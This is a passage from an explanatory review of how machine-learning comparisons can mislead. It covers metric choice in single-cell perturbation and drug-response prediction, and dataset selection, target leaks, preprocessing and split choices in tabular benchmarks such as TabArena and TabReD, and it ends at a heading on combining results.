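Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that the widely shared copy of one of the four datasets mislabels many perturbed cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had downloaded that copy, but their conclusion doesn't depend on that dataset, because the two other single-gene datasets showed the same trend.

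### A shift that all perturbations share

Critics replied that these metrics make the mean look better than it is. The first reason is that many perturbations change cells in the same way. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of perturbed RPE1 cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. Many perturbations damage chromosomes in this cell line, and the cells stop dividing in response. A method that has learned only this common response will predict part of every profile correctly.

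The effect on Pearson delta is easy to work out. This metric is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and observed changes from the control profile:

$$\text{Pearson delta} = \operatorname{cor}\big(\hat y - y^{\varnothing},\; y - y^{\varnothing}\big)$$

Write the observed change as $s + d$, where $s$ is the shift that all perturbations share and $d$ is the part specific to this one. The mean baseline predicts $s$. If $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated across genes, its score is

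$$\operatorname{cor}(s,\,s+d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\operatorname{Var}(d)/\operatorname{Var}(s)}}$$

The mean scores 0.89 when the shared shift has four times the variance of the perturbation-specific part, and 0.45 when it has a quarter of that variance. In both cases, it does not distinguish one perturbation from another.

Viñas Torné and colleagues compared the mean with CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. For unseen single genes, the mean had the best Pearson delta on all ten. When only the 20 genes that responded most were scored, scGPT beat the mean on three datasets, the same three where the shared shift was notably small. They propose measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the control cell, so that the mean predicts a change of zero for every gene and gets no credit for the shared shift. They concluded that predicting unseen perturbations is much harder than the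 usual scores suggest, though some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry (2026) argue in *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* that the same control cells also create a purely statistical problem. Pearson delta subtracts the measured control average, which contains sampling noise, from both the prediction and the observation. If a gene's control average is too low, its predicted and observed changes both look too high. These shared errors make the changes correlate even when the prediction is uninformative. Using separate control cells for the prediction and the observation removed this bias and substantially lowered scores on published datasets.

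Wong and colleagues show that the mean baseline can do well on one metric and no better than chance on another. On Pearson delta, averaged over three datasets, it beat GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10. They also used a rank score, which measures whether a perturbation's true profile is closer to its own prediction than to the predictions for other perturbations. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions average 0.5. The mean baseline scored 0.5 because it gives every perturbation the same prediction.

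These arguments apply to Pearson delta, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used as a secondary check. Their main measure is an error computed directly between profiles. It doesn't depend on the choice of reference, as *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) points out, but it has a different weakness.

### Why the mean does well under plain squared error

Most perturbations noticeably change only a small share of genes. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary squared error therefore mostly measures how well a method predicts genes that don't respond. An invented example shows how this favours the mean.

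Suppose a perturbation moves 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit from their average over all perturbed cells and leaves the other 990 at that average. A baseline that predicts each gene's average is off by 1 on the ten genes and exactly right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 10/1,000 = 0.010. A more informative method is off by only 0.2 on each of the ten genes but by 0.12 on each of the others, so its mean squared error is higher, at (10 × 0.04 + 990 × 0.0144)/1,000 = 0.015. It would beat the baseline only if its typical error on the other 990 genes were below about 0.098.

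Mejia and colleagues instead weight each gene by how strongly it responds:

$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_g w_g\,(\hat y_g - y_g)^2, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

They calculate the weights separately for each perturbation:

1. For every gene, compare the cells that received this perturbation with the cells that received any other. The result is a t-score, the difference in averages divided by its uncertainty.
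2. Drop the sign and rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Square the scores, which increases the contrast, and divide by their total.

In the example, suppose the ten responding genes have a rescaled score of 1 and the other 990 have a score of 0.1. Squaring the scores gives the ten genes 10/(10 + 990 × 0.01), or about 50%, of the total weight, compared with 9% without squaring. With the squared weights, the mean has a weighted error of 0.50 because it misses all ten genes by a full unit, while the informative method has a weighted error of 0.03.

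| Prediction | Plain squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of perturbed cells | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Responding genes nearly right, errors of 0.12 elsewhere | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Responding genes nearly right, errors of 0.5 elsewhere | 0.248 | 0.14 |

The last row shows a drawback of the weighting. The method in that row gives false readings for 990 genes, and its plain error is 25 times the mean's, yet its weighted error is much lower than the mean's. A biologist who used it to find out which genes respond would get many false positives.

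The weighting also matters for training. Developers often train these methods to minimize plain squared error, which pushes predictions towards the mean. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had noticed that for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations. Changing the metric cannot make such predictions informative, but changing how the methods are trained might. When Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS on the gene-pair dataset to minimize the weighted error, that error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the test pairs.

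That result has two limits. The retraining test compared GEARS with the control profile and the mean, but not with the additive baseline that had beaten it on the same dataset. On the harder task of predicting unseen single genes, the gain was smaller, and the retrained GEARS outperformed the mean only on the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

### Calibrating a metric with two references

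A weighted error of 0.3 means little by itself. Mejia and colleagues propose placing it between a negative reference, which contains no specific information about the perturbation, and a positive one, which contains about as much as the experiment can provide. The mean serves as the negative reference. For the positive one they randomly split the cells that received a perturbation into two halves and use one half to predict the other, which they call a technical duplicate. With errors $E$, a method's place on the scale is

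$$\frac{E_{\text{neg}}-E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{neg}}-E_{\text{pos}}}$$

If the mean has an error of 0.50, the duplicate 0.10 and the method 0.30, the method is halfway between them.

Like the correction for chance, this rescaling keeps the order of methods on a single perturbation. Its main use is to test the metric. If the positive reference doesn't clearly beat the negative one, the metric can't be used to identify good predictions. On one large dataset, the duplicate had a worse unweighted squared error than either the mean or the control profile, because each half contained only 32 cells, which made its average noisy. With the weighted error, the duplicate ranked first, as a positive reference should.

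The duplicate isn't a strict upper limit, because a method that pools many perturbations could average away noise that remains in 32 cells. *OCCAM* (2026), which introduces a new prediction method, plots the experiment's reproducibility next to its results and labels it "not a ceiling".

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Plain squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently well calibrated. Under the well-calibrated metrics, deep methods beat the mean, the control profile and linear baselines, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

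The difference between those last two results is central to the dispute. The mean is uninformative, so a metric under which it wins may well be flawed. But a flaw that favours constant predictions doesn't explain why the additive baseline wins, because that baseline uses the measured effects of both genes to give each pair its own prediction.

Some of the researchers have a commercial or professional interest in the outcome of this dispute. "Diversity by Design" has six authors, five of whom work for Shift Bioscience, a company that has presented the later results as support for using such methods to find drug targets. The sixth, Bo Wang, helped to develop scGPT. Readers can check their argument about the metric by arithmetic, but other researchers need to confirm the claim that deep methods perform better.

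So far that confirmation is mixed. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* (2026) also weights or selects the responding genes and calibrates each metric against reference points. It finds that deep methods often still do not meaningfully outperform simple linear baselines on seven datasets. Both studies use similar metrics, so the metric alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the strength of the linear baselines or the choice of datasets may. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) suggests another reason for conflicting averages. Across nine datasets, simple baselines had nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, while others still contained a reproducible effect that the baselines missed.

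In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla accepts that the new metrics are better at exposing constant predictions, but objects that the reference depends on the dataset and the split. If researchers calculate it from all perturbations, information about the test set enters the metric. If they use only the training perturbations, scores from different splits are no longer comparable.

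In their November 2025 talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed a drawback for each of six metrics, including plain squared error and Pearson delta with either reference. For example, measuring changes from the perturbed average is robust to the shared shift but leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be.

### A drug-response contest with two metrics

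The same problem arises when the perturbation is a drug. In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) predicted how a line of human immune cells responds to compounds whose chemical structures were not in the training data. They worked at a hackathon, using data from a public contest that covered 14,026 compounds and 12,995 genes. At first they didn't have the contest's official gene weights, so they used a substitute that gave less weight to genes with higher variance. The official metric uses the weighting of Mejia and colleagues.

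| Method | Error (rank), substitute metric | Error (rank), official metric |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on chemical features | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network that also uses similar compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of the most similar known compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear regression on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear regression on structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
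| Mean response | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

Linear regression on fingerprints, which record the fragments in a molecule, fell from first place to fifth, and a neural network took the lead. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of methods changed order, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change when they describe the ranking as inverted almost end to end. But their own conclusion did reverse, since they had first decided that the linear method was the one to beat and that the neural networks were a liability.

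The margins under the official metric are small. The best network's error is 3% below that of linear regression on fingerprints and 8% below the mean's. Bisht and Agarwal had limited computing power, so they tested the networks on only two splits of the training compounds, and they had no access to the contest's test answers. But the gap between the second network and the fingerprint regression was 0.012, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.014 over 5,611 compounds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of compounds. The mean won under neither metric, but the choice of metric still decided which of the informative methods won.

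### How many genes to score

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) kept the metrics fixed and varied the number of genes scored. It compared six methods and two constant baselines on six datasets, each with five splits. One metric was precision, the share of the top $N$ genes a method predicted would change that were also among the top $N$ observed to change. Raising $N$ from 50 to its largest value (4,000 where enough genes were available) changed the winner on precision in 86.7% of the 30 combinations of dataset and split. For squared error, correlation and a related overlap score, the winner changed in no more than a third of the combinations.

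The instability came largely from the evaluation software. Many methods predict a single average profile, but the software requires one profile per cell, so it copies the prediction for each cell. It then runs a significance test against the control cells to determine which genes the method predicts will change. The copies add no information, but the test treats them as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as for a single prediction.

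The result was long lists of supposedly changed genes. The test found a significant change in 67% of all combinations of perturbation and gene, and in 69% even for the baseline that always predicts the average control profile. This does little harm at small $N$, because the software sorts the list by the size of the predicted change, largest first, but at large $N$ precision depends on genes that should not be on the list.

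Panagopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the methods at $N$ of 50, 100 and 200. The best overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using features from a catalogue of gene functions. Neither side had paid much attention to this family of methods in a dispute about deep networks and linear baselines. Selected results, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation | Precision |
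|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, gene functions | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.20 |
| Random forest, scFoundation features | 11.77 | 51.92 | 6.61 |
| Mean | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.15 |
| Linear method of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.15 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.29 |

Even here, the overall winner had a higher squared error than the mean. The second random forest, which took its features from a pretrained foundation model, had the lowest squared error. This suggests that such models can be useful even if their own predictions are not the best. The study used default settings throughout and left out scGPT, so it doesn't rule out that a well-tuned deep method could do better.

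### What depends on the intended use

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues established that the published methods, run much as their developers recommended, did not justify the claims made for them. That finding has held up fairly well for gene pairs, because the additive baseline is informative and still hard to beat. Their critics established that losing to the mean on plain squared error or Pearson delta is poor evidence that a method has learned nothing about individual perturbations. It is still unclear whether deep methods beat good linear baselines on unseen genes. In a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" and advise choosing metrics by the intended application.

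The application determines which baseline is a serious rival as well as which metric to use:

| Intended use | Suitable metric | Baselines to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a whole expression profile | Squared error over all genes or the most active ones | Mean, linear; additive for pairs |
| Find the genes that a perturbation changes | Weighted error, plus a count of false alarms | Mean, linear, random forest |
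| Choose between candidate perturbations | Rank score | Linear, random forest |
| Find pairs with surprising effects | Share of true interactions found at a fixed rate of false alarms | No change |

The mean baseline predicts the same profile for every gene, so it cannot help a company choose between 500 candidates, however low its error. A useful model must therefore at least beat the mean on a rank score. If the company already has measurements from another type of cell, a stronger baseline is to assume that each perturbation has the same effect in the new cells. "OCCAM" includes both baselines.

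For some uses, a predicted expression profile is only a step towards the outcome of interest. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting such outcomes directly, for example how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted.

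## Drawing datasets from a shared repository

The two studies that disagree about gene-perturbation methods under similar metrics also used different datasets. Few researchers who compare learning methods collect their own data. Most download it from a public repository, often using a list of datasets that someone else has already selected. That list determines which problems the conclusion is about and can also determine which method wins.

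### How datasets reach a comparison

Tschalzev and colleagues point out that most shared dataset repositories accept open uploads and do little to check quality. Graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, started the UCI repository in 1987, and it still takes donated datasets. On OpenML, anyone can upload a dataset and define a task on it, which specifies the column to predict and the split into training and test data. Kaggle hosts prediction contests with data from companies, along with datasets uploaded by users. Hugging Face also lets account holders publish datasets.

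People upload data to accompany a paper or give students an exercise, and much of it was never meant for testing prediction methods. A company that predicts loan defaults from several hundred columns of customer records has little reason to publish those records.

Researchers then filter these repositories into published collections. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues published a collection of about 45 datasets in 2022 to compare tree methods with neural networks. TabZilla started with 196 datasets, and TALENT has 300. Compilers often filter partly by computer, using recorded properties such as the number of rows or the score of a simple baseline, but a program can't check whether the rows describe anything real.

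In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) checked 100 datasets from popular academic collections by hand. Thirteen had no traceable source or came from an undocumented simulation. Another 25 held data that is not naturally tabular, such as images flattened into rows of numbers, for which specialists use other methods. Eleven contained leaks, which let a method score well by using information it would not have in real use.

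### What selection does to an average

A biased selection can produce a lead where none exists. Let $g_j$ be method A's lead over method B on problem $j$, and let $\pi_j$ be the probability that data from this problem end up in the collection. In a large collection, the average lead differs from the average over all problems by

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,\,g)}{\bar\pi}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of inclusion. Suppose half of all real problems have small tables, on which A leads by 2 points, and half have large tables, on which A trails by 2 points. The methods are equally good on average. If a small table has a 40% chance of inclusion and a large one 10%, the collection will show A ahead by (0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 1.2 points.

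Adding more datasets from the same source doesn't remove this bias. A comparison on 300 datasets estimates the 1.2 points more precisely than one on 30, but the true average is still zero.

The bias disappears if a dataset's probability of inclusion is unrelated to one method's lead over another. Old data, for instance, would not cause bias if the methods ranked the same on old and new problems. But a table's size and number of columns affect both whether it gets into a collection and which method does well on it.

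### Convenience and copied lists

Researchers tend to reuse a dataset once it is easy to download and familiar to reviewers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied dataset use in the Papers with Code database and found that research communities increasingly concentrated on a few datasets. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

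*Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking* (Kohli, Feurer and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 recent papers on tabular data and the 187 datasets they used. On average, each paper used fewer than ten of them, and half of the datasets were more than 20 years old.

Research on software-defect prediction, which aims to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs, relies heavily on one source of data. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. The median paper used 10 datasets, with a range of 1 to 365. Almost all the papers reused existing data, mostly from a single group of collections called Promise. The audit concludes that researchers risk overfitting to a repository whose compilers valued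 convenience more than representativeness.

The audit counted each new release of a program as another dataset, although successive releases share most of their code. Ten datasets can therefore provide less evidence than ten separate programs would. If ten papers each test on the same ten datasets, their agreement is only weak evidence that the results hold for other software.

Researchers who copy a list of datasets from an earlier paper also copy its practical problems. Of the 101 papers, 34 had no link or specific reference to their data, and 24 of the other 67 had at least one broken link, so readers often couldn't tell which data the researchers had used. The audit did not test whether other datasets would have changed the papers' conclusions.

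Overlap is common in tabular research too. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gathered the datasets of 13 earlier collections. The collections had 1,619 entries but only 1,053 different names, and 254 of the names belonged to alternative versions of other datasets. Of these, 118 were physics formulas known as the Feynman equations and 62 came from one family of artificial functions. These two groups would make up more than a sixth of a benchmark that included one dataset for each name.

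Licences also restrict which datasets a benchmark can use. Erickson and colleagues had to drop several promising datasets because of restrictive licences, mostly the default terms of Kaggle contests. Only four of the 100 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined came from such contests, even though contest data often represent a problem that a company wanted to solve.

### Filters that suit one family of methods

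A dataset filter can favour one method even when the researcher chose the filter for a neutral reason. TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained for use on new tables, handled at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns in its 2025 release. On the 33 TabArena datasets within those limits, it had the best average result, although its lead over the other top methods was not always statistically significant. A researcher who sets a limit of 10,000 rows to save computing time therefore picks conditions that suit TabPFNv2. That limit is reasonable only if the researcher's claim is about small tables.

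Grinsztajn and colleagues removed missing values and columns with very many categories because they considered these side issues. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes difficulties that analysts meet in practice and that some methods handle better than others. Conclusions from the collection therefore apply to tables that have already been simplified in these ways.

### Datasets picked by their earlier results

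The most direct way to select datasets is to run the methods, then choose datasets by the scores. TabZilla used this approach to reduce 196 datasets to 36 hard ones. These were meant to separate good methods from bad ones, but the scores used to choose them came from poorly tuned methods.

The dataset monks-problems-2 entered the collection because it was supposedly hard for boosted trees. When Tschalzev and colleagues tuned a boosted-tree program on it with 100 trials, the program achieved a perfect log loss of 0.0. The other methods they tried also solved it, so the dataset had been hard only for the earlier setup.

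Choosing datasets by their results also exaggerated correlations. The correlation of −0.90 mentioned earlier, between the neural networks' advantage over trees and how closely single inputs track the answer, came from the 36 chosen datasets. Across all 196, it was −0.41. Of the three other properties that Tschalzev and colleagues compared, two also had stronger correlations in the smaller set and one had a weaker correlation. When researchers choose datasets that show large differences between methods, they also choose those where noise or poor tuning enlarged the difference.

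### How far the selection can change a ranking

The ranking of two methods with different strengths can reverse when a researcher drops a few datasets. Suppose A beats B by 3, 2, 1 and 1 points on four datasets and loses by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points on four others. A leads on average over all eight. Of the 70 ways to pick four of these datasets, A leads in 35, the two tie in 11, and B leads in 24, so a researcher who prefers B could choose any of 24 reasonable-looking selections that favor it.

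SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of language understanding, such as answering questions about a passage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked some 55 models by their average score on every possible selection of four of these tests. The 70 selections produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in their top three or top five.

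The experiment gives strong reason to doubt a claim that one model is the best of 55 based on four tests, but little reason to doubt that a good model beats a poor one. Most of the models were variants of the transformer, so many were probably close in quality, and their order could easily change from one selection to another. Even so, more than 45 of the 55 models never came first under any selection.

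Researchers have more freedom to choose their tests when a field has no standard set. Dehghani and colleagues name recommender systems and reinforcement learning as fields where researchers can pick tests that suit their method.

Rubachev and colleagues compared an earlier academic collection of tabular datasets with TabReD, their collection of eight new ones. Four of the new datasets come from Kaggle contests and four from systems in use at a large technology company, and they cover problems such as loan defaults and delivery times. The table shows how much better or worse several methods did, on average, than a plain neural network. One of these methods, TabR, is a neural network that looks up similar training rows before it predicts.

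| Data | XGBoost | Group of networks with encoded numbers | TabR | Longer training on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier academic collection | +2.21% | +2.47% | +1.34% | +1.30% |
| TabReD | +0.91% | +1.28% | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| TabReD, 20 most useful columns only | +0.97% | +0.98% | +1.09% | −0.13% |

All four methods beat the plain network on the academic collection, but two of them did worse than it on TabReD. TabR's good results on the academic data did not carry over to TabReD.

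One reason may be the number of columns. The median TabReD dataset has 261, while the median is 13 in the Grinsztajn collection and 23 in TabZilla. When Rubachev and colleagues kept only the 20 most useful columns (last row), TabR went from last place to first. Its method of finding similar rows may work badly when many columns are noisy or repeat each other. The three leading scores in the table's last row are nearly equal, though, and dropping the other columns made the plain network 5.65% worse, so a company would not want to discard most of its columns just to improve TabR's rank.

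TabReD is not a random sample either. Rubachev and colleagues acknowledge that it favours large industrial problems and leaves out medicine, science and social data. Its results show that conclusions drawn from academic collections can fail on other data, but they don't show how often those conclusions would fail on hospital records.

### Inputs that give away the answer

A target leak is an input that reveals the answer and would not be available in real use. In the hospital comparison, a column naming the ward that readmitted the patient would be a leak, because the hospital fills it in only after the patient returns.

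Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 7 of the 44 datasets they checked from the Grinsztajn collection. Three had target leaks, and in the other four the random split let information pass from test to training data. Tschalzev and colleagues found target leaks in three more datasets, which brings the total to ten datasets with leaks, six of which have target leaks.

| Dataset | What the method had to predict | What gave the answer away |
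|---|---|---|
| nyc-taxi | Tip for a taxi ride | The total payment, which includes the tip |
| Brazilian_houses | Total cost of a house | Rent, property tax and fire insurance, which are parts of the total |
| medical_charges | Average total payment for hospital patients | Quantities that make up the payment |
| sulfur | One of two related measurements | The other measurement |
| SGEMM | Time a computer takes to multiply two matrices | Three other timings of the multiplication |
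| visualizing_soil | A soil property | The compilers chose the wrong column as the target, which made the task trivial |

Removing the leak doesn't always make a dataset usable. In medical_charges, the compilers' preprocessing had left only the leaking columns as inputs. In SGEMM, models using the remaining inputs predicted no better than a baseline that ignores them.

On the datasets they could test, Tschalzev and colleagues found that the leaks had inflated every method's score. Removing them often changed the methods' ranking too, though the effect varied between datasets. A change in ranking is plausible because methods differ in how well they exploit a leak. If the target is the sum of several columns, a linear method can recover it almost exactly, while boosted trees have to approximate it in steps, so the comparison mostly measures how well each method can add columns.

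Some leaks would have been easy to avoid. For example, the OpenML description of the taxi data suggests leaving out the total payment. OpenML also lets uploaders mark columns that methods should ignore, but for many datasets these marks are missing or incomplete, so an automatic download includes the leaking columns.

Tschalzev and colleagues recommend looking more closely at any dataset on which every method scores close to perfect. This check finds the most obvious leaks, but a column that reveals the answer for only a tenth of the cases could raise scores slightly and still change the ranking of methods. The researcher therefore also has to find out when each column's value becomes known.

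### Misleading versions and harmful preprocessing

On OpenML, a higher version number means only that somebody later uploaded another dataset under the same name. The newer one may be a correction or a copy that another researcher changed for a particular study. Tschalzev and colleagues believe this is why the Grinsztajn collection includes an altered copy of seattlecrime6, a table of crime reports. Methods had to predict a "reported time" that the description doesn't explain and that differs greatly from the column in the original data.

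Erickson and colleagues found tables throughout the 13 collections that shared a name but had different columns, preprocessing or even targets. Scores for one dataset name in two papers may therefore not be comparable. Some datasets also appeared under more than one name, because organizers of old contests had published altered copies of known datasets under meaningless names, and later collections included both the originals and the copies.

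Preprocessing is whatever somebody does to the data before training, such as filling gaps or converting dates to numbers. It can throw away information or present it in a form that suits only some methods. Tschalzev and colleagues show how simple repairs changed comparisons on several datasets:

- **Taxi rides:** the compilers' version had replaced the start and end times with separate numbers for day, hour and minute. Adding the length of the ride as a column reversed which of the two families, trees or neural networks, did better.
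- **Electricity prices:** the date column was a plain number, which favoured tree methods. When the researchers treated each date as a category, all the methods became almost perfect and the difference between them nearly vanished.
- **The guillermo dataset:** it has more than 4,000 columns, and trees were clearly ahead. With only the 200 most important columns, a neural network called TabM was slightly better on average.

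Tschalzev and colleagues selected these cases to show the problem, so we can't infer from them how many datasets would react this way. One might also object that a good method should cope with 4,000 columns without help. Both versions of the comparison are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one their claim concerns. The original version tests methods on data as they arrive, and the repaired version tests them after the work an experienced analyst would do first.

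Repairing a dataset can also introduce errors. If a researcher uses the whole dataset to choose which 200 columns to keep, that choice is based partly on the test answers. Each step like this has to use only the training data.

Tschalzev and colleagues want repositories to link each altered dataset to its original and to offer a default task for it. The task would specify the target, preprocessing, splits, validation rule and metric, and include the score of a strong baseline. Researchers could still define other tasks, but they would no longer have to guess what the uploader intended.

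### Random splits where order matters

A random split is misleading when neighbouring rows resemble each other. In a dataset on bicycle hire, methods have to predict how many bicycles are in use at a given hour. Suppose 200 were in use at nine o'clock and 260 at eleven. If both hours are in the training data, a method can predict 230 for ten o'clock without having learned anything about weather or commuting, but in real use the eleven o'clock figure would not be available yet.

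Rows can also be related for reasons other than time. One dataset on hand gestures comes from seven videos of three people. A random split puts moments from the same video in both the training and test data, so the score doesn't measure how well a method would recognize a fourth person's gestures. Methods that look up similar training rows, such as TabR, benefit most from this kind of leak. TabR gained a great deal from it on a dataset of Facebook posts that includes the same posts at several points in time.

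When data change over time, practitioners in industry usually train on earlier rows and test on later ones. After setting aside faulty datasets, Rubachev and colleagues counted 53 whose contents could drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for such a split. Similarly, Erickson and colleagues found that 68 of the 119 datasets that met all their other criteria needed a split by time or by group, and only 51 suited a random one.

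To measure the effect, Rubachev and colleagues scored methods on TabReD with both a time split and a random split. With the time split, the group of networks beat the plain network by 1.28%, and XGBoost beat it by 0.91%. With the random split, XGBoost had the larger gain over the plain network, 2.02% compared with 0.96% for the group of networks. A researcher who used the random split would have recommended the wrong method for predicting future cases.

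TabR was 2.78% below the plain network with the time split and 0.60% above it with the random split. Most of that difference came from one weather dataset, while XGBoost's change was spread more widely across the datasets. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may perform worse under drift, or may benefit from the leak that a random split creates, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

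Time splits have a weakness too, because they usually test only one period. In TabReD's restaurant data, the validation and test periods together run from about 21 December to 3 January, which is not a typical time for kitchens. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates would show whether the ranking depends on the season.

The right split also depends on the purpose. Rubachev and colleagues count the electricity data as leaky under a random split. Tschalzev and colleagues reply that the same split is reasonable if the task is to fill gaps in a past record, because the later values are available. A paper that uses a random split on dated rows should therefore say it tests gap-filling, not forecasting.

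### Selecting datasets for a new comparison

The researcher should first define the population that the conclusion is meant to cover. Erickson and colleagues limited TabArena to real prediction tasks with independent rows and between 500 and 250,000 training examples. For the hospital claim, the population might be records of adult patients at discharge, from hospitals with at least 10,000 past cases. Because the predictions concern future patients, every dataset also needs admission dates. These criteria exclude convenient datasets on credit scores or flower species, even if a repository offers many of them.

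Next, the researcher has to write down the inclusion rules before running any method. TabArena has ten, covering matters such as data origin, licensing and whether the task raises ethical concerns. Each rule should depend on the data or the task, not on which method does well. TabArena also excludes trivial datasets, on which a method always scores perfectly or several methods tie for the best score. This rule depends on results, but it removed nothing because no trivial datasets remained after the other rules were applied.

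Then somebody has to look at each dataset. Two members of the TabArena team did this for the whole list, and they report that it often meant reading the paper that had introduced the data. For a hospital table, the main questions are:

1. Who collected the records, for what purpose, and which version is this?
2. Does each row describe a patient or a stay? If patients can appear twice, all their rows must go on the same side of the split.
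3. When does the hospital fill in each column? Anything it records after discharge has to go.
4. What has somebody already done to the data, and did any step use the test rows?

Removing near-duplicates takes more than comparing names. Erickson and colleagues first matched names by computer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They then searched by hand for the same data under different names, altered versions of one dataset, and several datasets from one source that represent the same task, such as the software datasets kc1 to kc3. In the hospital comparison, the researcher would count two extracts from one national database as one dataset, or treat them as a group when combining the results.

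The paper should report which datasets the researcher excluded and why. Erickson and colleagues published notes on every dataset, so others can challenge their decisions. They stopped checking a dataset at the first clear reason to exclude it, so their totals understate how common each fault is. If a fault comes to light only after the methods have run, the researcher should check all the other datasets for it and publish the scores with and without the faulty dataset. Otherwise, the researcher may stop looking for faults as soon as the favoured method wins.

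Few datasets survived these rules. The counts below show how many from earlier collections did:

| Collection | Datasets that met TabArena's rules |
|---|---|
| TabZilla | 13 of 196 |
| Grinsztajn | 12 of 47 |
| OpenML-CC18 | 9 of 72 |
| TALENT | 39 of 300 |
| TabReD | 0 of 8 |

Some of the other datasets were excluded because they were too small, duplicated another dataset or had an unsuitable licence, not because they were defective. None of TabReD's datasets were included because they all call for a time split, which TabArena's first version doesn't cover. TabArena, the collection with the strictest rules, therefore leaves out the kind of data that many companies have.

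Careful curators can also disagree. Rubachev and colleagues think that a dataset of Miami house sales needs a time split, and that Bioresponse, which describes molecules, isn't really tabular. TabArena includes both and uses random splits. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that strict selection reduces statistical power, since 51 datasets give less than 300. If the hospital researcher finds only four suitable datasets, narrowing the claim to those four hospitals is better than adding unsuitable data.

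### TabArena in 2026

Most dataset collections are not updated after publication, so their faults remain. TabArena's maintainers planned to correct faults in theirs, accept new datasets and methods, and keep a public ranking. Its methods have changed faster than its data. *Position* (May 2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, still describes TabArena as having 51 datasets: 30 for binary classification, 8 for multiclass classification, and 13 for regression.

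At the launch in 2025, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost was in first place after ordinary tuning, and neural networks led when each method could combine several of its tuned versions. By mid-2026, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, pretrained networks for tables held the top four places among single methods. The best boosted trees were about 240 points lower on the Elo scale, a rating based on pairwise wins. A 240-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate of

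$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-240/400}} \approx 0.80$$

so the leading network should beat the best trees on about four datasets in five of the kind that TabArena includes.

Developers now use the collection to present new methods. Mindful Modeler's *Tabular ML is entering a new benchmark era* notes that the report on TabPFN-3, one of the top four, includes results on TabArena. Some of TabArena's authors also build methods that it ranks. Lennart Purucker, who jointly led the choice of datasets, and Frank Hutter, who supervised him on the project, both helped to create TabPFNv2. Hutter is also affiliated with a company that develops pretrained networks for tables. The authors disclose these interests in the paper, and developers of rival methods can use the published notes to check whether a rule on dataset size or origin favoured the authors' own methods.

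## Combining results across datasets

A comparison on twelve hospital datasets gives each method twelve scores, and one method rarely leads on all of them. Researchers have to combine the scores to name an overall winner, and different ways of combining them can produce different winners. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that TabArena's leaderboard displayed five summaries side by side in June 2026, with an Elo rating as the main one.

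### What the common summaries assume

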